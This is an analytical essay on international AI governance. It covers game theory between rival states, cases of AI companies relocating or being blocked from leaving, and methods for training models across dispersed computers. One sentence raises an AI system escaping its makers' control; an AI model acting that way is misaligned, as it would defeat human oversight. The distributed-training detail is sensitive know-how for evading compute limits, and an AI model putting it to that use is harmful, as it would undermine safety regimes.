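When the danger is taken into account, a state should refrain if its rival refrains and build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think global competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

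In this example, if the expected loss from disaster is c and a state puts the chance that its rival will refrain at q, refraining is better when q > 1/c. With a loss of 3, the state needs to be only a little over 33% confident that its rival will refrain, and with a loss of 1.25, more than 80%. Inspections can raise q, and evidence of danger can raise c. If the loss is below 1, each state would gain by building even if it knew that the other would not, so promises and inspections would not be enough and an authority would also need to punish cheating.

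Analysts disagree about which game-theory model fits the rivalry between the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Martin and Kelly think restraint is rational for both countries. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries could then acquire the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. But the forum essay's writer added in a later discussion that both governments may prefer a race even to a pause that both would keep, if they consider the danger very small and value winning more than they fear losing.

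History gives little reason to expect major powers to accept a common authority over AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of such powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The possibility that an AI system might escape its makers' control would give them an unusual reason for restraint, but only if they believed the danger was real. The United States evidently doesn't yet see enough reason to join an international scheme, since its president rejected any such scheme in September 2026. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, nevertheless thinks neither the United States nor China can fully deal with the risks alone.

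August, an AI auditor, expects no general pause because stopping first would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. August proposes that each country require developers to register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. These duties are much less burdensome than a halt, so a country could adopt them without waiting for its rivals.

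The American government has so far chosen something weaker than a common authority, the voluntary commitments on frontier AI that the White House and several leading companies published in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes them as a path toward self-regulation. Audits and reports could warn other countries about a dangerous project, but they wouldn't stop a government that wanted it to continue.

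### An authority nobody can leave

An authority that no developer could escape could itself do harm. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way to govern. Mueller warns that centralised power could also backfire on the people who proposed it.

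A common authority's mistakes are easier to notice when some countries remain outside its control. For example, it might ban training above 10^24 FLOP when serious danger begins only at 10^27. Nobody would learn what benefits the ban had prevented if every country obeyed it, but if a few stayed outside, people could see that their larger models were useful and did no great harm, and could ask for a higher limit. Officials may also be less likely to favour their own country's companies, or to steal secrets during inspections, if the developers they mistreat can leave. These worries apply to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits on everyone else.

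But the experiment is useful only if the country that tries it bears most of the risk. A government can relax its copyright rules for AI while others watch the results. If it allows the development of systems that might cause a pandemic, it puts everyone at risk, and the damage may be impossible to undo. The freedom to move abroad that lets careful researchers escape a foolish rule also lets reckless ones escape a wise one.

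One answer is to limit the authority's mandate. Bostrom's argument supports institutions that can prevent civilisational disasters, and he says they need not make states cooperate on other matters. An authority could inspect large clusters and test for dangerous capabilities but have no power over speech, privacy or copyright. This would leave open many useful ways to escape control. But a limited purpose doesn't guarantee fair rule. Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also satisfy his argument.

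*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points out that governments have managed global risks before. Existing treaties show how states can keep control of an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü once led, inspects sites and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons, and its member states elect a 41-member council, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, used a joint commission that decided by consensus. Requiring consensus makes it hard for such a commission to abuse either country, but it also prevents the commission from overruling a country that stops allowing inspections, as Russia did in 2023.

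States could also divide power among several institutions, so that the people who set a limit don't also inspect developers and hear their appeals. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Companies might find such an assembly harder to capture than a permanent agency, though it would need experts to advise it and states to enforce its decisions.

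Under an international monopoly, a single international project would do all the most advanced work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests that this would need less invasive monitoring than a system with many developers, but might erode national sovereignty. A monopoly would also leave no independent laboratory to check the project's claims about what is safe.

Governments could postpone this choice until the danger is clearer. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress toward global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Bostrom argues that negotiations can take decades, while the time between a clear warning and a disaster may be very short. He suggests that states could build some surveillance powers in advance and leave them mostly unused, but concedes that this would make later oppression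 easier. A register of large chip clusters carries less of this risk than cameras in homes, so states could more safely prepare limits on training than limits on what individuals do with models.

### What a leaky limit is worth

Whether the world needs an authority and whether developers could evade it are separate questions. Ball's warning about underground development concerns evasion, and it could be correct even if AI were extremely dangerous. Mueller's criticism of artificial general intelligence concerns need, so it could be correct even if inspectors could find every chip. Proving that developers could evade a limit therefore doesn't prove that the danger is small, nor does proving a great danger show that a limit would work. If there is no great danger, easy evasion is an advantage because it reduces the harm an unnecessary authority can do.

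A limit can also be worth having even if some actors evade it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* treats success in arms control as a matter of degree, since even the Chemical Weapons Convention has violators. Ansari would judge controls on AI hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence, and does not expect them to prevent all tampering. Such evidence is enough if other states can respond before the violator builds something dangerous.

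Evasion matters least when the danger comes from the leading developer. If a limit stopped the largest laboratories and an evader continued with one-hundredth of their compute, the evader would be roughly one to four years behind, according to estimates that Barnett cites. Toner similarly argues that export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could reduce the number of groups able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

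If every developer adds some risk, the value of a limit that some of them escape depends on how much risk each one adds. Suppose n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of at least one disaster in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical limit that stops 18 of 20 developers for ten years.

| Each developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster | Risk over ten years without the limit | Risk with the limit |
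|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 18% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The limit leaks equally in both rows. It prevents most of the expected harm in the first and almost none in the second.

Delay can be valuable even if every developer eventually acquires the capability. Suppose a dangerous capability spreads one year after it first appears, defences are ready after three years, and each year in between carries a 40% chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk over those two years is 64%. A limit that delays the spread by one year reduces the risk to 40%, and a two-year delay removes it. This depends on governments building the defences in the meantime, because otherwise the limit only postpones the attacks.

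A limit that some developers can evade fails when any one developer can cause the disaster at any date and no defence is possible. It may still delay the disaster by some years, which are valuable in themselves and might allow someone to find a defence after all. But it could also make the disaster more likely. Suppose a careful laboratory would run a 2% risk of disaster by building the first superintelligence, a reckless one would run a 30% risk, and the first system settles the outcome for everyone. If the careful laboratory obeys the limit and the reckless one evades it, the risk rises from 2% to 30%.

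## AI companies that moved, tried to or were stopped

Few AI companies have moved abroad to escape a government's rules. The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up that left Beijing for Singapore in 2025, sold itself to Meta and then had to undo the sale on China's orders. No leading American developer has left the United States, although some Europeans hoped in early 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would come to Europe.

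### Manus leaves Beijing

Butterfly Effect, a company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as market research or coding, with little supervision. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, notes that the company doesn't build its own models and runs its agent on Western ones. It therefore owned software and know-how but needed no large cluster of training chips, which made it much easier to move than a company that trains frontier models.

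The company had reasons to escape both American and Chinese rules. In April 2025 it raised $75 million from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and the US Treasury began to investigate whether the investment broke American limits on funding Chinese technology (Yan 2026, *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*). Chinese rules made it hard for start-ups to transfer intellectual property and capital abroad. A Singaporean company might also find it easier to buy advanced Nvidia chips, according to Gordon (2026) in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. In July the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China from 120 to 40.

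Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion, promising that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China. Neither company notified the Chinese authorities. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry and said that any business that exports technology, transfers data or makes acquisitions across borders must obey Chinese law. In March officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and then barred them from leaving the country.

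On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Yan calls the deal the first acquisition in Chinese AI that regulators publicly stopped under China's 2020 security review rules. By the time of the order, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and Manus's investors had received their money.

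Meta insisted that the deal was legal, but it complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had created since the sale (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). It formally became independent on 1 September, with its founders back in charge. Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders paid Meta $2 billion for the company, according to sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

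In May, Yan thought Manus might well close because new investors would stay away. But in October it raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

### What the move achieved

Moving to Singapore let Manus find an American buyer and stay open to customers worldwide. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Manus's annualized revenue was about $100 million when Meta bought it and about $500 million by June 2026. But China still controlled whom the company could sell itself to. Manus has since considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

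Lawyers who studied the order concluded that the regulator had ignored the company's legal address. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) says the regulator instead weighed where the engineers developed the technology, where they gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese company, which no longer existed. Another law firm, O'Melveny, notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no legal entity.

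This reading of the law was open to challenge. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the 2020 rules apply to investments within China's territory, and the company Meta bought was in Singapore. China has since strengthened its position with new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The Jerusalem Post describes them as the first comprehensive legal basis for forcing companies to undo completed deals overseas.

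Singapore didn't defend the company. One of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China's intervention had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin Global, *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026). Singapore is small and trades with both countries, so it has little reason to fight either of them over a start-up.

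China's practical leverage probably mattered more than its legal argument. Xiao and Ji were in Beijing, where officials could stop them from leaving. Tencent and other investors do most of their business in China. China blocks Meta's social networks, but Meta still earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there. Everyone involved still had something to lose in the country Manus had left. They could have ignored the same order from an authority without this leverage.

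The reversal was also slow. The order came 17 weeks after Meta completed the purchase, and Manus became independent 18 weeks after the order. In the first months after the purchase, Meta's engineers worked alongside the people who had built the agent, and no regulator can erase what they learned. This may not have mattered much to China, which got the company back. But if the asset had been the weights of a dangerous model, someone could have copied them in an afternoon, and returning the company to its old owners would not have removed the copies. So although the case is good evidence that a powerful state can reverse a sale, it is weak evidence that a state can take back a capability others have already learned or copied.

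Yan also warns against generalising from Manus. The company allegedly moved intellectual property to Singapore without the necessary approvals, and its buyer, Meta, was a large American company. Many other AI and robotics companies with links to China have merged or listed abroad without trouble, and Beijing showed no alarm at Manus's move until Meta became involved. If Manus had stayed independent in Singapore, China might never have acted.

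The United States has also looked beyond where a company has its headquarters. TikTok has its international headquarters in Singapore and a Singaporean chief executive, but a 2024 American law threatened to ban the app because ByteDance, a Chinese company, owned it. *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* (Mandal, 2026) describes the settlement, which left ByteDance with 19.9% of a new company that runs the American service.

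Gordon expects some Chinese founders to respond by starting their companies abroad. China would then have no Chinese-founded company or locally developed product to claim, although it could still pressure founders with family or business there. Tighter control over departures may therefore keep existing companies in China but cause future founders to leave.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to companies that wanted to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters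 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

If these rules had existed in 2025, Manus might have needed permission to take its technology to Singapore. The government could then have blocked the transfer, which is easier than reversing it a year later.

The draft is much more lenient toward open-source software and open-weight models. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would give new open-source exports a simplified licence. A Chinese company that couldn't move a model to Singapore might therefore still be able to publish it, and anyone in Singapore, including the company's former staff, could then download it.

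The exemption for published models makes sense if the main purpose is to keep valuable companies and unpublished methods in China. Open-weight models have won Chinese developers many users abroad, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But the ministry also says it aims to prevent misuse, and the exemption is a serious gap for that purpose because published models are available to people who would misuse them as well as to legitimate customers.

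### The idea of moving Anthropic to Europe

Early in 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe.

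Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks those hoping to attract a frontier developer to Europe misunderstood what one is. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* describes these developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", so persuading their engineers that they would like Paris isn't enough. Anthropic was about to receive roughly a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips through a single 2.2-gigawatt project, and it had further capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. By comparison, all the public AI supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint computing programme, had about 57,000 accelerators in total.

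The ratio between the two figures is about 17 to 1, though this is only a rough comparison because the chips differ in power and the European figure leaves out private data centres. Leicht says that Europe would be "orders of magnitude short", which these figures don't quite support. The argument about time is stronger. A planned one-gigawatt supercomputer in France had only a preliminary agreement, and the EU's proposed AI "gigafactories" would start operating in 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic expected the next year or two to be decisive, so it couldn't wait for them.

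Moving would also have interfered with Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Leicht thinks the company wanted to list in New York before OpenAI did, to attract the first wave of investors wanting to own part of an AI developer. If it moved, it would have to explain itself to investors again and perhaps settle for a weaker listing in London in late 2027. The American government had already punished Anthropic over a contract and would probably punish it more severely for trying to leave.

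Anthropic stayed and went to court. A federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The company's conflict with its own government was serious, but it concerned contracts and didn't stop Anthropic from training models.

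Leicht favours a gradual alternative in which allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. Governments could offer long contracts, lower corporate taxes, quick permits for power stations and exemptions from copyright and data protection rules. A country that hosts part of a developer's computing can threaten to switch off the data centre if the developer cuts off the country's access to the best models.

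Such a spread would give more governments a data centre they could inspect or shut down, so an agreement would depend less on the United States. But governments would also compete to offer developers looser rules, and a developer with sites in five countries could more easily shift work away from any that became strict.

### Could the United States stop a company from leaving?

Anders Woodruff goes further than Leicht, arguing in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could use existing powers to block a departure and probably would. A company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape American control, and the government could obstruct nearly all of these moves.

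Advanced chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can change by executive order. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who break the rules can go to prison.

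A company couldn't easily leave in secret. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees and ship perhaps millions of chips, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. Banks, cloud providers and shipping companies that helped would face penalties too. Some employees could leave with their own savings and what they remembered, but Woodruff thinks their new company would fall behind the frontier unless the old one had been extremely far ahead. Even data centres abroad or in space wouldn't solve the problem, because the United States could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software unless they stopped supplying the company.

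The critics' simplest objection is that AI companies rent many of their chips, so a company could move its headquarters to Europe and go on using data centres in the United States. It could, but this would change little, because Woodruff has in mind a company that wants to be free of American pressure, and one that depends on American data centres would still be subject to it. Leicht expects that the American government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to those data centres.

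A better objection is to Woodruff's claim that moving the company's intellectual property would be illegal. Critics doubt that export controls currently cover model weights. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, just before companies had to start complying. A president could bring back a similar rule, but the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and it isn't clear whether that would protect weights. Federal judges relied partly on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

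This gap matters more for safety than for business. A company that moved abroad with its weights but few chips couldn't serve millions of customers or train a successor, so its rivals would soon overtake it. But it could still run its existing model, and if that model was dangerous, keeping the chips in America would not contain the danger.

Critics also doubt that the government has the will to act, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China. Woodruff accepts this as weak evidence of a more permissive attitude but thinks the cases differ. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, and the government can stop them later. A company's departure brings few such benefits and is hard to reverse.

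The argument is weakest for a slow departure. Over several years, where companies install new chips matters more than where today's chips are. The United States has also let researchers leave one at a time. The founders of Mistral, France's leading developer, came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and nobody tried to keep them. Woodruff expects even a gradual move to provoke a backlash, but officials would have to decide which new foreign data centre or transferred team was one too many. If a company followed Leicht's advice and described each step as American expansion, officials might never have an obvious moment to object.

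Woodruff seems right about a sudden move by a leading company. If so, American developers can't credibly threaten to leave in order to prevent federal regulation. The same powers would help the United States enforce an international limit on its own companies if it ever agreed to one.

### Threats to leave and products kept out of Europe

Companies have made such threats anyway. In May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. In September it announced an office in Dublin, its first in the EU, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

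OpenAI got part of what it wanted. *Time* revealed in June 2023 that the company had been lobbying European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and the final Act doesn't treat them that way. Other companies and several governments also wanted a lighter law, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of one remark that was withdrawn within two days.

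In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that California's proposed AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies wouldn't escape the bill by leaving, because it covered any company that did business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. The state has since passed a milder law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

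Holding back a product is more common than leaving and costs less. Several companies have launched AI products elsewhere before releasing them in Europe.

| Product | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | Launched in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU | Reached the EU two months later |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Postponed its European launch in June 2024 | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
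| Apple Intelligence | Held back from iPhones in the EU when it launched in October 2024 | Arrived five months later |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Launched in December 2024 without the EU | Reached the EU in February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that accept images | Licence denied to people and companies based in the EU, from Llama 3.2 in September 2024 | Llama 4 kept the exclusion in April 2025 |

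Most of these products reached Europe within a year, some with changes. Google added privacy controls to Bard after discussions with Ireland's data protection regulator, and Meta's assistant launched in Europe with fewer features than it had in the United States. This is roughly what one would expect of companies that found European rules inconvenient but still wanted European customers.

The table is poor evidence about rules on AI safety, because the disputes mostly concerned other laws. Ireland's regulator objected to Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' posts, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large technology companies to make their products work with competitors' products. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025.

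Keeping a product out of a market also does nothing to limit its development. Meta still trained the Llama models and released them elsewhere. The European exclusion was mostly a formality, since Europeans could still find copies of the weights online, and the licence let them use products that other companies built with the models. When a company stays out of a strict market, residents gain some privacy protection but almost no protection from a model that could help to start a pandemic.

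### Data centres in orbit

Companies want to put data centres in space mainly for the power. In some orbits the sun shines almost all the time, and operators don't have to wait for a grid connection or a building permit. Because no country owns outer space, orbit might also look like a way to avoid regulation.

An orbital data centre on the American register is as much under American law as one in Texas. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

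The important choice is which state registers the space object. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, this must be a "launching state", meaning one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they agree on which one registers the object. A company could set up in a lenient country, get that country's government to procure a launch from elsewhere, and register its satellites there, much as shipowners register ships in Panama.

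This would be harder than registering a ship. A state that provides the launch site shares liability for damage the satellite causes, so it has a reason to care what it launches. Few countries can launch heavy cargo, and one American company, SpaceX, carries most of the world's satellites to orbit. The owner would also need radio links to the ground and advanced chips, which only a few factories make. A central authority could refuse launches, chips or radio links to any owner who hadn't accepted its rules.

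Once the satellite was in orbit, though, enforcement would be difficult. Astronomers and air forces can easily track a large object, but inspectors can't examine its chips there. If the state that registered it refused to act, other governments could jam its signals or arrest its owners on the ground. If that failed, they would have to disable or destroy it, which could create debris and start a conflict. Governments would therefore need to inspect the hardware before launch.

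The early projects were tiny. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 computing satellites, the first of a planned 2,800. Together they could reportedly perform 5 quadrillion operations a second, about as many as two or three H100s at low precision. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, which it used to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites.

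Those first satellites had far less power than frontier training needs. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 of the chips would need nearly 13 megawatts. The original solar arrays of the International Space Station, which together stretch longer than a football pitch, produce at most about 120 kilowatts. A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that frontier developers use, would need more than 100 such sets of arrays, plus radiators to shed the heat. SpaceX's plans would far exceed this if the company carried them out, but the computers would be under the control of an American company with large government contracts. A more likely long-term problem is a state that registers its own orbital cluster and refuses inspection, much as it might refuse inspectors at a military base.

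### How far the cases reach

These cases omit relocations that leave no record. Manus became news because a famous company bought it and a government objected. A founder who registers a company in Singapore from the start, or a researcher who quietly takes a job abroad, attracts no such attention. The visible failures may therefore make relocation look harder than it is, particularly for small companies that never seek a buyer.

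None of these companies faced a ban on its main work either. Manus wanted investment and a buyer, Anthropic was in a dispute over contract terms, and the companies that held products back from Europe wanted to avoid legal trouble over data or competition. All of them could keep developing AI without moving, which they could not do under a ban.

All of them also dealt with one state's rules while other states followed different ones. A worldwide regime would leave a company fewer places to go, so relocating should be harder than it was for Manus. But China and the United States had reason to hold on to AI companies because each wanted to deny its rival an advantage. A government that disliked an international limit might instead welcome a company fleeing that limit.

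The governments best at keeping AI companies in the country could stay outside a common authority. If the United States never joins one, its power to stop Anthropic from leaving would also keep the company outside that authority's control.

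## Training AI across dispersed computers

A developer who can't take a large cluster abroad could split it up and train one model on chips spread across many sites. Several groups have openly trained models this way over ordinary internet connections. Their largest finished run used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest known frontier run.

### Why the chips normally sit together

During training, chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to each of the model's weights that would slightly improve its predictions. Under data parallelism, a common way to share the work, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. They average their gradients before starting the next batch, so the copies stay identical. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues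 (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among several, which must pass intermediate results back and forth. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads only about 7.5 megabytes (60 megabits) a second.

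Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over such connections with ordinary data parallelism. If each gradient is 32 bits and every participant must send and receive a full set, one exchange involves 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 megabits a second, that takes eight days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which means about 235,000 exchanges, and these alone would take about 5,000 years.

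Distance also causes delays, because light travels through fibre-optic cable at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and every connection along the way adds a little time. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch researcher Ege Erdil calls frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Epoch is more optimistic in its review of the field, because newer methods greatly reduce how much data the sites have to send.

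### Synchronising less often

The best known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends only this total change.
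4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin the next round with the result.

Each site i starts a round with the shared weights θ and ends it with its own weights θᵢ. The average change across k sites is Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ). In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − Δ, which is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds.

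Using eight sites, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In Epoch's example, communicating 500 times less would cut the time spent exchanging data from 5,000 years to about ten.

Developers can also compress what they send. For Covenant-72B, a model from the start-up Covenant AI, each participant divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is the 146-fold compression mentioned earlier. Participants stored what they left out and added it to the next round, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent. They also synchronised only every 30 steps, so traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400 overall. In Epoch's example,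 that would leave a little over a year of exchanges, and sites can do part of this exchange while they keep computing.

Under DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Another approach, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, so people with consumer chips can take part. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, but Avraham and colleagues compress these about 100-fold. Larger models also suit this approach better. Doubling the width of the layers roughly doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

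### What dispersal costs

While the sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging those copies produces a model that has learned less than a single model trained on all the data. According to research that Epoch cites, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect again, training at n sites takes 1.5^(log₈ n) times as much compute as training at one to get the same result. That is 2.25 times as much for 64 sites and about 6 times as much for 10,000. Epoch calls the last figure naive, and nobody has tried this kind of run with nearly that many sites.

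Small-scale tests have shown little loss of performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that models trained with Google DeepMind's latest version of DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. This needn't contradict Epoch's figure, because benchmark scores often rise slowly with compute, so a model can lose a third of its effective compute without scoring much worse.

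Dispersed chips also spend time waiting. In INTELLECT-1, a run organised by the start-up Prime Intellect, chips spread across continents were computing 83% of the time, and those within the United States 96%. Avraham and colleagues estimate that their own run, which relied mostly on consumer chips, was 63% as efficient as it would have been in a data centre.

A state with no legal way to train a model might accept a sixfold rise in the cost of training, even though a company competing at the frontier could hardly do so.

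### The runs so far

INTELLECT-1 was the first model with 10 billion weights to be trained across dispersed computers. Thirty contributors in five countries together lent up to 112 H100 chips at a time. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) that each site worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes merging its results with the others'. Synchronising every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduced the traffic between sites 400-fold.

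Covenant-72B was open to strangers, whereas Prime Intellect chose who could join. Strangers might send useless updates or copy someone else's. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator program that measured whether each participant's update improved the model. The program also checked whether the update helped most on the data assigned to that participant, and marked the update down if not. A blockchain system then rewarded the useful contributors.

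The table shows the main runs that trained a model from scratch, with compute estimated from the formula C = 6ND.

| Run | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 approved contributors |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
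| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable chips |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One company, renting from several providers |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Mostly owners of consumer chips |

The performance of these models depended on more than compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly more than Meta's Llama-2-70B at 65.6%, although it did worse on two tests of common sense. By the same formula, training Llama-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant AI got a similar result with a little over half the compute. Lidin and colleagues warn that the models also differed in their data and training recipes.

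Llama-2-70B came out in 2023, so even the best of these runs only matched a model more than two years old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier run. He thinks the technique could shift power away from the large laboratories, but only if it catches up with them.

The runs since March 2026 have used less compute. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it processed only about one token for every 90 weights, compared with Covenant-72B's 15 or so tokens per weight. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the developers only meant to show that the system worked, and stopped after two days because of the cost. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

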